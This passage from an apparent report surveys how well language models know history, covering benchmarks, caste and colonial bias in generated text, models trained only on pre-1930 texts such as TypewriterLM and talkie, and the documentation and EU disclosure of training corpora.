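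*What Do Language Models Know About the Past?*, a more recent paper presented at a conference in August 2026, uses a better outside standard. It compares six models' accounts of the American labour force with census figures from 1850 to 2024. The models did well on 1850–1880 and 1950–2024, and poorly on 1900–1940. Because the dip appeared in all six, whatever their size or design, the paper attributes it to gaps in the training text, and points to the copyright gap between the public domain and the internet.

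Copyright does not explain the dip well, because it has already expired on American books from most of the decades on which the models did badly and still covers most print from the 1950s to the 1980s, on which they did well. The census is a federal government work, so copyright does not restrict it in any decade. Web pages and textbooks may often restate figures for the post-war economy but seldom do so for 1910. Or occupations may have changed too quickly between 1900 and 1940 for a model to estimate them from the decades on either side. The study found that larger models shared the dip, which is still informative because larger models usually recall more from the same text.

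In *Total Recall?*, Federal Reserve economists Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked models for past economic statistics. The models gave some recent figures precisely, but did worse the older the figures were. In the French quiz, by contrast, the models did best on historical and timeless questions and worst on recent ones.

| Study | What models had to supply | Easier periods | Harder periods |
|---|---|---|---|
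| Hauser and colleagues | Features of past societies | Before 3000 BCE | After 1500 CE |
| *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* | Make-up of the US labour force | 1850–1880 and 1950–2024 | 1900–1940 |
| Crane and colleagues | Economic statistics | Recent years | Earlier years |
| Mosolova and Seddah | Quiz answers | Historical and timeless | Since 2000 |

These results are compatible if a model's accuracy depends on how often the available text repeats the kind of fact being tested. Encyclopedias and school websites repeat the dates of pharaohs, and news sites repeat last year's inflation rate. A model can then answer questions about a century's wars accurately but do poorly on questions about its wages, so a score for "the nineteenth century" is hard to interpret without knowing which facts were tested.

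### Newer models and harder questions

The 46% figure applies to 2024 models. Hauser's team said it wanted to test newer ones, such as OpenAI's o3, but AIMS Lab's page still lists only the original seven. Nobody seems to have published HiST-LLM scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that researchers have not systematically compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with other models on historical tasks.

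Newer models do very well on school history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) describes a test of eight models on the Polish school-leaving examination, which includes short answers and essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. These two models did about equally well on Polish and world history. The other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history. Grok 4, for example, got 91.7% on Polish history and 97.6% on world history. So the gap between national and world history has closed for the best models, at least for a country whose history is well covered in textbooks and whose past exam papers are probably in the training text.

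Models do much worse on questions that require the work of a historian. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduces HistBench (2026), which has 414 questions involving 29 ancient and modern languages. Some require a model to read a manuscript or interpret an image. Even with online search, GPT-4o got 18.6% right, Grok 3 got 17.6% and DeepSeek-R1 got 15.0%. The paper also introduces HistAgent, which gives GPT-4o tools for reading scans, translating and searching the scholarly literature. HistAgent got 28.5% right on the first attempt and 36.5% within two attempts.

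The underlying model was the same, so about ten of those points came from better tools. The low scores on HistBench therefore partly reflect trouble with sources, not only missing facts. All three of these models are old, and the researchers list no scores for current ones. In a related test, *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models research questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which ran for more than 1,300 years. Even the strongest model struggled with the complex questions.

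Asking a model for a complete list is a good test of whether it knows obscure facts, because the list includes less famous items, which are harder. For *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), 44 annotators used Wikipedia tables to write 9,045 questions, each with three to ten correct items. Answers are scored with F1, which penalises both missing and incorrect items. If a question has five correct items and a model lists four, three of them right, then 75% of its list is correct and it has found 60% of the answers, which F1 combines into a score of 67%.

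Without extended reasoning, the best of the 34 models, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0%. Reasoning raised every model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall and was the only model to pass 50% on questions that also asked for details about each item. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7% when it was given the Wikipedia page that held the answers. The models could assemble a list from a table in front of them, but could not recall enough of the table unaided.

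In ListQA, the models did best on South and North American subjects and worst on African and Asian ones, which is closer to what you would expect from the make-up of training text. The benchmark is a limited guide to history, however, because its questions concentrate on the years since 2000, especially 2017–2024, and 78% of them centre on the United States. Its subjects are also better documented than most, since they all have a table in Wikipedia.

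### Filling gaps with the dominant group

A hundred stories written by a model may each be believable and together still leave out most of a population, an error that checking individual statements would miss. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, looked for this error by having GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They asked for each kind of story 100 times, with or without a request to mention caste. They then identified by hand the religion or caste of the people in every story and compared the totals with India's 2011 census.

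Indian governments sort castes and tribes into four groups. Three qualify for affirmative action and are officially called Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. The fourth, the General castes, is socially dominant and was heavily over-represented in the stories. In stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the General castes' share was higher than in the population by 54 percentage points for births and 57 for deaths. The smallest excess in the death stories was 23 points, in Tamil Nadu.

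The researchers also showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one, which helped in some states but not others. In Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for another birth story overcorrected, leaving General castes under-represented. In Uttar Pradesh, General castes stayed well above their real share. Hindu families dominated the stories about religion, and asking for variety made little difference outside Odisha. In Odisha, the model produced more stories about tribal communities, but it usually described people as "tribal" without naming a tribe, much as German officials in Sāmoa recorded labourers as "Kuli". The model also made up caste names most often for Odisha, at 18.2%, compared with under 5% for each of the other three states.

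Marriages between caste groups were far more common in the wedding stories than they are in India. The researchers think GPT-4 Turbo was choosing the bride's caste and the groom's caste independently. If it did, the share of mixed couples would be Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of group i. For example, with three hypothetical groups at 50%, 30% and 20%, 62% of couples would be mixed. The rates in the stories were close to what the formula gives for each state. The stories thus reflected something like a population's mix of castes, but showed little sign of the rules that in practice limit marriage between them.

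Seth and colleagues argue that the model is more biased than its training text. They think a small statistical advantage for one group can turn into near-total dominance in the output, so adding more varied text might not be enough. The same amplification occurs when a model gives the most common birthplace for every colonel it does not know. But the researchers compared the stories with the census, not with the training text, which OpenAI has not published. If most English-language writing about Indian weddings describes well-off Hindu families, a model that reproduced the proportions in that writing exactly would produce similar stories. The researchers reply that there is plenty of digitised text by and about Indian Muslims, who make up 14% of the population and hardly appear in the stories. This makes amplification likely for religion, but the evidence on caste does not distinguish it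 from the effect of a skewed corpus.

Old records can also pass on the attitudes of the people who made them. *‘We can see a savage’* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,800 captions that the image generator Midjourney produced for photographs from "human zoos", the nineteenth- and twentieth-century shows that put colonised people on display. Of these captions, 54.5% flattened or ignored the culture of the people shown, 41.6% reduced them to ethnic types, 28.4% presented them as exotic or strange, 26.8% as childlike, and 11.1% as animals or objects. The captions also described traditional wedding clothes, for example, as a "costume".

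The categories overlap, and deciding whether a caption is exoticising takes judgement, so the exact percentages matter less than how common such language was. Alenichev and colleagues point out that models train on modern critical scholarship as well as on colonial archives. Even so, the captions stayed close to the view of the people who staged and took the photographs. Midjourney is an image generator, and a current language model might do better if asked who organised the exhibition and why.

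### What an answer key leaves out

A factual test needs a source for its correct answers, and for history that source is nearly always written. Facts that nobody recorded cannot become questions, so not knowing them does not lower a model's score. The stages that kept an event out of the training corpus often kept it out of the test as well.

The invented groups A and B from the chain of losses show how much this can hide. Of 10,000 events in each group, 1,000 from group A and 60 from group B are digitised, and filters then leave 800 and 36 in the corpus. If a test has one question about each digitised event, the corpus contains the answers to 80% of the questions about group A and 60% of those about group B, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. Measured against all 10,000 events in each group, the ratio is 22 to 1. The test misses nearly all of the difference, though every question may be fair and every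 answer correct.

This probably helps explain the small regional gaps in HiST-LLM. The Seshat researchers set out to cover every inhabited continent, but they worked mainly from publications in English, which are also common in training text. Seshat's databank records what scholars do not know or disagree about, but HiST-LLM uses only the entries with one of the four answers. "Nobody knows" is therefore never the right answer in the benchmark, though it would be for questions about many underdocumented people. ListQA gives no credit for that answer either.

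A test can also become circular more directly, if its answer key includes data generated by language models. *The Feverish Library* (Reddish, 2026) describes how the Seshat team has used language models to generate data on uprisings, coups and other crises in past states. Without thorough checking, a test that drew its answer key from such entries would compare models with one another.

One person's interests can shape a test too. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers that OpenAI released in 2024. Of the 362 questions about the Global South, 128 concerned Colombia, and 117 of those asked when a Colombian municipality was founded. One contributor wrote all 117, which make up 2.7% of the test and almost a third of its questions about the Global South. A developer could raise a model's score nearly three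 points by adding one list of Colombian towns and their founding dates to the training text, and the model would then seem to know more about the Global South.

Zahra and colleagues also examined the 15,401 web links that the question writers cited as evidence. Encyclopedias were the main source for 72.8% of the questions, and community sources for under 0.1%. Only 1% of the links led to a Wikipedia in a language other than English, and nearly half of those led to Spanish pages about Colombian municipalities. One question asks in which year the municipality of Sonsón, in Antioquia, was founded. There is an official answer, but the question treats the start of a colonial administrative unit as the start of the place, which leaves out the people who lived there before. An editorial, *Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities* (2026), argues that a humanities benchmark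 begins when somebody decides what counts as an entity.

The audit's counts are more reliable than its scores. Zahra and colleagues rated each question for cultural bias on six scales, and had two people rate 52 of the questions separately. Agreement between the two raters was 0.94 on whether a question demands a single answer, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was −0.40, worse than chance, on whether a question leaves out the Global South or shows it through a colonial lens. Zahra and colleagues say that this scale needs more work.

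That disagreement is a good argument for the kind of test they criticise. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran allowed only closed, objective questions in ListQA because, they argue, asking for the ten best restaurants would test whether a model had read one particular website. They fixed the dates in their questions so that the answers would not change, citing a finding that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular test sets already have outdated answers. With single checkable facts, they could audit a sample of 481 questions and find errors in only 1.7%, and could grade 34 models automatically with results very close to those of human graders. None of that would be possible with questions on which careful readers disagree. Zahra and colleagues accept that OpenAI is open about how narrow SimpleQA is, but they object to people reading its scores as a measure of knowledge in general.

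Changing the format of a test can alter the result as much as changing its subject. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five history benchmarks and finds that scores fall sharply as tests move from questions already in training text to new ones, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open answers. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond current models. But the tests differ in many ways at once, so comparing five of them can't show which difference lowers the scores. The leading models also scored about 96% on the short answers and essays in the Polish examination, which weakens the claim about open answers. That result doesn't weaken the claim about familiar questions, because past examination papers are easy to find and may have been in the training text.

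The studies that used a census came closest to avoiding the circularity. A census is meant to count everyone, including people who left no letters and have no encyclopedia article. Researchers can therefore use it as a reference population, as they used the press directories for British newspapers, to show that a model's picture of a society is missing whole groups. They cannot use it to test what a model knows about any one of those people beyond the few facts a census records, and no census is available for most of the societies in Seshat.

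## Models trained only on old texts

Comparing a model's picture of a society with a census can reveal a gap but cannot explain it. The training text might, but most developers do not publish it. History models are easier to examine because their makers train them only on text written before a chosen year, known as the cutoff, and take most of it from library collections. Someone who knows what the library holds can therefore investigate which of the model's gaps come from the collection.

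### Building TypewriterLM

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Scanned books from Harvard Library make up 97.68% of that text, and books from the British Library another 1.69%. British parliamentary debates contribute 0.36% and trials at the Old Bailey 0.07%. Pamphlets from the American Revolution come to about 80,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Although the collection runs to 1913, most of its text dates from the nineteenth century.

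Later information can leak into old text through library stamps, modern notes or wrong dates. To keep it out of the model's training data, Luo and colleagues deleted ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, and the lines that credit shorthand writers and editors. This also removed much of the evidence of who made and kept each text.

Some texts from after the cutoff remained in the training data, and the model produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers could trace both answers to volumes of long-running series because they had the whole corpus to search. The catalogue had dated these volumes by the year their series began.

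Teaching the model to answer questions risked another leak, because developers normally use examples written by living people or current models. Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if its words came from a source document of the period, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". However, a current model, Claude Opus, wrote the first thousand questions to match these answers, and people checked the questions for later knowledge.

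### A cutoff test built on Wikipedia

To check the cutoff, the researchers took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's century timelines. They first measured how improbable the model found each description, using the same penalty that drives training:

bits per byte = total penalty / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

A higher score means a more surprising event. If the penalties for a description of 100 bytes, or roughly 100 letters, add up to 70, the score is about 1.0. The history models' scores began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while a modern Llama model's scores stayed nearly flat.

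Then they asked each model what it knew about an event and when it happened. They kept only the questions that a small version of Gemini 3.1 answered correctly, and used the same model to grade the replies. Under the strict standard, which required the right year and some correct information beyond the question, TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, or 20.3% if the year did not matter. For events after the cutoff, its strict score was 0.1%.

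This works fairly well as a test of leakage, though a model that recalls little will also show little leakage. As a test of historical knowledge, it has the same circularity as other benchmarks, because it includes only events that appeared in a Wikipedia timeline and were familiar to Gemini. TypewriterLM missed more than nine in ten of even these well-known events, so its failure to produce information about an obscure person does not show that Harvard's library has no book about them.

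Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus centres on the United States and Britain and does not represent records from other English-speaking regions or in other languages. They also did not vary the mix of sources, so nobody can tell whether the small share of court testimony affects the model.

### How the other models compare

The largest of the four models here is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they list books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law as sources, but don't give each one's share. They are mainly interested in AI, and want to know how well a model can predict events after its cutoff, whether it could arrive at later inventions unaided, and whether a model that has never seen a computer program can learn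 to write one.

Talkie's developers also trained a twin of the same design on modern web pages. The twin beat talkie on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap. In the cutoff test, talkie recalled 34.5% of events from before its cutoff under the strict standard, far more than any other history model. Before it was trained in conversation, it recalled 2.9%. That training probably helped it produce facts it had already stored, but it could also have added some, because Claude models judged its answers and took part in its practice conversations.

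Ranke-4B, named after the nineteenth-century German historian Leopold von Ranke, is a family of models with different cutoff dates. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth built it to avoid hindsight (*History LLMs*). A historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the Holocaust, and a model trained on modern text has the same problem whatever instructions it is given. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish, gives Ranke-4B's size and cutoff dates.

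TimeCapsule is much smaller and uses an unusual mixture of texts. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) collected 136,302 documents from the Internet Archive, most of them British and 37% of them parliamentary or legal. They present the model as a way to explore Victorian ideas, including prejudices.

| Model | Parameters | Text | Period | Main stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1700–1913 | Studying language and society without later knowledge |
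| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Before 1931 | Testing forecasting and generalisation |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | Reconstructing past beliefs without hindsight |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words | 1800–1875 | Interpreting Victorian ideas |

Strict cutoffs and cautious training can themselves create gaps. In the online discussion *History LLMs* (iamwil, 2025), Göttlich explained that his team drops documents with doubtful publication dates. This is a sensible way to keep later knowledge out, but it probably excludes more handbills and cheap pamphlets than bound books, which usually carry a date. Grigorian and Yaghoobian stopped training after half a pass through their text to limit memorisation, so documents in the other half had no effect on the model.

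### The dispute over talkie

talkie's makers put it online as a chatbot and advertised it as a language model "from 1930". In July 2026 three doctoral students, two in history and one in computer science, objected. Polay, Farr and Jack, in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, argue that the makers took printed English sources that were easy to find and ready to use, when they should have built a corpus with diverse perspectives. The result, they write, speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice", which they take to be white, male and elite. When someone asked talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child, it refused and said that the races should be kept separate. A casual user, they say, could take such an answer for what everyone in 1930 thought.

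Farr discussed sources with Levine and Radford five months before the release. She asked what they would include and leave out, and how they would acknowledge the gaps. She says they showed only vague interest.

The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release and is much more enthusiastic about it, found evidence for part of this complaint. He asked 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and home, as he reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* The answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London as physicians, journalists or gentlemen. Some were compositors, who set type, so even manual workers could come from the printing trade. When he asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860.

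The corpus may not be the only cause of talkie's narrow voice. The makers taught the chatbot to converse partly from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, and Breen thinks this gave it late Victorian parlour manners, even though the underlying model was trained on plenty of text from the 1920s. He suggests teaching the same model to converse from Old Bailey transcripts instead, which would be an easy way to find out how much of that voice comes from the manuals.

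The makers had already explained their choices when the critique appeared. American copyright law determined the cutoff date, and Duvenaud told a podcast that the 1930s were the most recent point with "almost zero legal headaches". They used mainly English texts because checking the data takes close familiarity with the documents and they are native English speakers. They call adding other languages a high priority, partly to include more diverse perspectives. For research on forecasting, a large body of reliably dated text matters more than a balanced one.

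Polay and colleagues concede that the handwritten, short-lived and multilingual sources needed for anything close to the full archive do not exist in machine-readable form. Talkie's makers therefore could not have trained on them in 2026, but they could have published a list of what they did use. Outsiders can search TypewriterLM's corpus for the source of an odd answer, but they cannot do the same for talkie. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing talkie* that Levine has said the team intends to share the data, or at least scripts for rebuilding it. That would meet the critics' most practical request.

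The two sides also disagree about what to do with bigoted answers. The makers did not want to put "their thumb on the scale" by training later values into the model. Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of texts had already skewed the model. After the release, the makers added a second model that hides some answers behind a warning and a button marked "Show it anyway". The critics would prefer a warning that the answer reflects a narrow and incomplete view of the past.

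Grigorian and Yaghoobian make the fullest case for leaving prejudice in models trained on old texts, which they call "archival honesty". They argue that a model that refuses to produce racist or imperialist text is useless for studying racism and empire. In TimeCapsule's internal representation of words, "progress" is close to "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", while in a modern model it is close to "improvement" and "machine". Training that association away would hide what a historian of empire wants to study.

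This is a good argument against cleaning up a research model's output, but a weaker defence of the choice of texts. TimeCapsule's corpus has 4.99 masculine pronouns for every feminine one, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian keep the imbalance as historically accurate. It is accurate for the books and reports in the corpus, but women made up about half the population, and adding their letters and diaries would not make the corpus less accurate. Developers could also add a clear label, such as the one the critics ask for, without removing any of the prejudice.

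### A model of print and the people of 1913

These models can support some kinds of claims better than others. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Thierry Poibeau argues that the models capture the structure of surviving archives, shaped by literacy, genre and preservation, rather than past minds or populations. He proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, discourse and populations.

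TimeCapsule's result for "progress" is good evidence that the word tended to appear near words about empire in the scanned documents. With some knowledge of who wrote those documents, it also supports a claim about how educated Britons wrote about progress, but it is very little evidence of what a farm labourer believed in 1875.

Even claims about what these models show about their texts need care. When asked about a computer, TimeCapsule described a lung that was "enlarged and hypertrophied". Its makers interpreted this as Victorian reasoning that linked calculation to the statistics of life and death, and those statistics to disease. A simpler explanation is that TimeCapsule, a small model trained on many medical books, began writing a medical case report. Its makers could test this by asking the same question many times and checking whether unfamiliar words unrelated to computers also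 produce descriptions of lungs.

A collection of texts printed up to 1913 differs from the population of 1913 in several ways. TypewriterLM's corpus goes back two centuries, so people who were dead by 1913 wrote much of it. Writers count in proportion to how much they published, so a novelist with three million words in the corpus has as much weight as 300 people with one 10,000-word pamphlet each. People who published nothing can appear only in other people's words. India is the fourth most frequent place name in TimeCapsule's corpus, behind London, England and France, but Grigorian and Yaghoobian find that distant territories appear mostly as places to govern, trade with, convert or fight over. A count of mentions would therefore make India look better documented than it is.

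Ranke-4B's makers accept much of this. In their project description, quoted in the online discussion, they invite readers to imagine interviewing "thousands of educated individuals from 1913", but they also warn that published text "skews educated and toward dominant viewpoints".

The best test of how well models represent past writing is also limited by what was published. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language sources published between 1831 and 1930. The team sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books from Bombay, Madras and Peking. Such books are a tiny share of an unweighted corpus. Even so, the team says that published writing is rooted "disproportionately in elite experience" and that a test of what people on the streets of 1850 thought would be very difficult to build.

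On fill-in-the-blank questions, talkie gave the genuine period answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, against 18.2% for its counterpart trained on the web. But when models had to write their own passages for a given context, talkie's conversational version scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. The stronger commercial models still tended towards caricature, with needless "thees" and exaggeratedly pious women. A current commercial model is therefore the better choice for a chatbot that imitates the past, while talkie is better for measuring how likely a phrase was in the print of the time. Underwood and colleagues do not think any model is yet good enough for research of that kind.

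Talking to a history model can change what people believe about the past. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict the model's moral judgements. Those who talked with talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral than they are now. Surveys suggest that this belief is an illusion, so the change was probably an improvement. But the researchers warn that a conversation with such a model cannot establish what people of the time believed. The participants had revised their view of a whole society after talking with a model trained on its published English.

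## Documenting what a corpus contains and lacks

Luo and colleagues could explain how TypewriterLM had learned about Czechoslovakia because they could search its whole corpus. Talkie's critics wanted at least a list of its sources. Documentation gives outsiders some access to a corpus through written descriptions, search tools and software that links a model's output to matching text. These methods show fairly well what a corpus contains, but they are much less useful for finding what it lacks.

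### Descriptions, search and tracing

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the specifications that manufacturers supply with an electronic component. The dataset's makers answer dozens of questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who will maintain it. They also state whether the dataset is a sample and, if so, of what larger set, which bears directly on historical gaps. Most web corpora are samples of the pages that a crawler happened to reach.

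In the same year, the linguist Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of language. A data statement describes the people behind the text, including their variety of the language, age, gender and background, and when, where and for whom they wrote or spoke. A statement for the files of German Sāmoa would list German officials as the writers, so a reader would see that the Chinese labourers were not among them. But a team that has scraped a billion web pages doesn't know who wrote them, and would leave most of the form blank.

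Archivists have a much older form of documentation, the finding aid, which is a guide to one body of records. The international standard for archival description has fields for the history of the person or office that created the records, who has held them since, what archivists destroyed, and where related papers are. If a general's letters stop in 1802, a historian can learn from a good finding aid whether the archive discarded the later ones or never received them. Pretraining corpora seldom come with such details, yet builders reuse one another's datasets for new purposes, as Desai and colleagues point out. Academic researchers made BookCorpus to train a model that compares sentences, and Google later used the corpus to train BERT, an influential early language model.

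Search tools let readers check a corpus for themselves. BigScience built one for ROOTS, and WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") covers Dolma. Some of the fastest tools use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it, as in a dictionary. This puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side, so the software can count them by finding only the first and the last. It halves the search range at each step, so finding each end takes about 42 steps in a corpus of four trillion tokens.

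A search like this looks for a string of characters. "Sans Souci" returns the palaces as well as the colonel, "Kuli" returns every labourer whom a clerk recorded by that word instead of a name, and a search for any name misses the places where recognition software misread it. The number of matches, whether zero or a thousand, therefore doesn't prove whether the corpus mentions a particular person.

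Tracing tools start from the model's answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training text, keeps the longer and rarer ones, and shows documents that contain them. If a model has invented a life for an obscure writer, the tool might match "was born in Charleston, South Carolina" to thousands of documents, none of which mentions the writer. That would strongly suggest confabulation. However, a match does not show that a particular document caused the answer, and the tool misses documents that give the same fact in other words.

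### What a reader can learn from Common Corpus

Common Corpus, developed under the lead of the French company Pleias, is a good test of documentation because it is open and contains a great deal of historical text. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), several other recent collections of openly licensed text are in English. Suppose a reader wants to know what Common Corpus contains about people enslaved in the United States and the French Caribbean.

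Our reader can start with the published descriptions. Hugging Face's *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* gives the size of each part. The largest, with about 927 billion tokens, holds public-domain books and newspapers. Another 388 billion tokens are financial and legal documents, including the Caselaw Access Project, a collection of American court decisions. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions, adds that most of the corpus is in English and French, with at least a billion tokens in each of more than 30 languages. The corpus therefore probably contains a lot about slavery, in the two languages that matter most for these places.

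The reader can also infer who probably wrote these accounts. Planters, journalists, travellers and judges wrote most of the public-domain print that mentions enslaved people, and in American court decisions enslaved people often appear as property in disputes over wills, sales and debts. Modern historians have corrected much of this, but many of their books, including Trouillot's, are in copyright, so a corpus of freely usable text has to leave them out.

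The token counts do not show how many enslaved people the corpus names, or whether it records anything about them beyond a name. Finding out would require searching the text, where many of these people appear with only a first name. The builders corrected recognition errors, which should help, but they also filtered out text that they considered toxic or of little educational value. Newspaper advertisements for runaways are among the few documents that describe individual enslaved people, often with their names, skills and scars. An educational filter could easily discard a page of old advertisements, and a toxicity filter could remove it for its language. Checking whether either filter did so would require comparing the corpus with the unfiltered text.

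### Two meanings of provenance

The Data Provenance Initiative, the volunteer group that measured how many of C4's sources had blocked crawlers, set out to help developers who were combining datasets without knowing where they came from or whether the law allowed their use. For its first audit, in 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and often gave the wrong one. They published the corrected records in a tool that lets developers pick datasets by licence, source and language.

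The Initiative mostly uses "provenance" to mean a chain of custody, which covers where a text originated, whether anyone has tampered with it, and who can grant permission to use it. Its discussion of harm to creators mainly concerns artists and writers who want payment, control and credit. When it lists the creators of a dataset, it names universities, companies and other organisations, and hardly mentions the workers who labelled the data.

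Over decades, archivists such as Tom Nesmith have moved away from the idea that a record has one creator. Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor argued in 2016 that an archivist has duties to the person who created a record, the people it describes, the people who use it, and the wider community it affects. Licences mainly address the duties to the creator.

The Sāmoan file on "Kuli. No. 323" illustrates the difference. Its provenance could be complete by the Initiative's standard, since a German colonial office created it, the archive that holds it is known, and any copyright has probably expired. A developer could use it without misgivings. An archivist would also ask why the office numbered its labourers, what it wanted from them, and whether their descendants would agree to the file's release. Those questions would alert a user that the labourers' names are missing.

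Still, the archival critique shouldn't count against the Initiative's results. Investigating the social circumstances of a text requires first finding out where it came from, and the Initiative traced the origins of datasets whose makers had left no usable record. Its researchers also looked beyond licences in a later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. They found that the number of languages and places covered had grown, but coverage had not become significantly more balanced since 2013.

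Writing an archival description of every document in a web corpus is also infeasible. At ten minutes each, a billion documents would take about 167 million hours, or more than 90,000 years of full-time work. Archivists avoid this by describing whole bodies of records together. A corpus builder could do the same for each newspaper run, court series or large website, and a few thousand descriptions would cover much of a collection like Common Corpus. Even with a standard form, someone would have to be trained and paid to write them.

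### The European Union's template

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they use to train general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must use. The rule covers all stages of training, for open models as well as commercial ones. It does not require companies to report the documents that a model looks up while answering.

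On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025.

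The Commission hopes the summaries will help people who build products on a model assess how diverse its data is, and help researchers judge its limitations. But it also wants to protect trade secrets, and doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the digital rights group Open Future, criticises the Commission for settling for broad ranges instead of the precise figures the group had proposed for the size and composition of the data.

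Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, shows how this works in practice.

| Topic | What the template asks for | What Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | A description, with a focus on the EU's official languages | Seven examples, including Basque and Breton |
| Regional or demographic character | A description, if the information is "readily available" | No entry |
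| Large public datasets | A name and link for each | Common Crawl, with no version, and unnamed datasets on two websites |
| Websites that the company's crawler visited | The top 10% of domains by amount of text | Types of site, but no list |
| Other sources | A description in words | "Acquired physical texts" |

A reader could not identify a historical gap from these answers. The "physical texts" might be thousands of local histories or last year's paperbacks. Even a complete list of the top domains would tend to leave out a village history society's website, because the list ranks sites by the amount of text taken from them.

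Anthropic's answers are fairly typical of the large companies'. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one and have none. It grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+. Makers of small open models did much better, and Pleias got an A and an A+ for its first family of models. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had listed the specific websites it crawled as of August, when the lab had found 39 summaries.

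In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe a method for grading developers' public summaries of their training content on up to 242 details, and apply it to the first five summaries they found. A high grade means that a developer filled in the template well, but the template has few questions about history. Bria AI, an image company, got a B+ and an A partly because it trained only on licensed data, which the template also has few questions about. The most helpful summary for a small community came from SpeakLeash, a Polish project, whose developers mentioned in an optional comments box that they had included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. A Kashubian historian would still need to find out what those pages cover.

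California has had a similar law since January 2026, although xAI, which makes the Grok models, is fighting it in court. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that more detailed disclosure under either law would still show what a dataset contains but not why. He writes that builders make decisions piecemeal and later describe them as an orderly process, which hides the points where someone could have objected.

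### Why a list of contents cannot show what is missing

A description of a corpus tells readers how much it contains about a group, but to identify what is missing, they also need to know how much there could have been. In the invented example of groups A and B, the finished corpus has 800 events from A and 36 from B. Readers can't tell from these totals alone whether people neglected group B or whether it was much smaller. An outside list, or reference population, settles the question, but only for losses that happened after somebody drew up the list.

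| Outside list | Share of A's list in the corpus | Share of B's list in the corpus | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitised records (1,000 for A, 60 for B) | 80% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Records in archives (2,500 and 600) | 32% | 6% | 5.3 to 1 |
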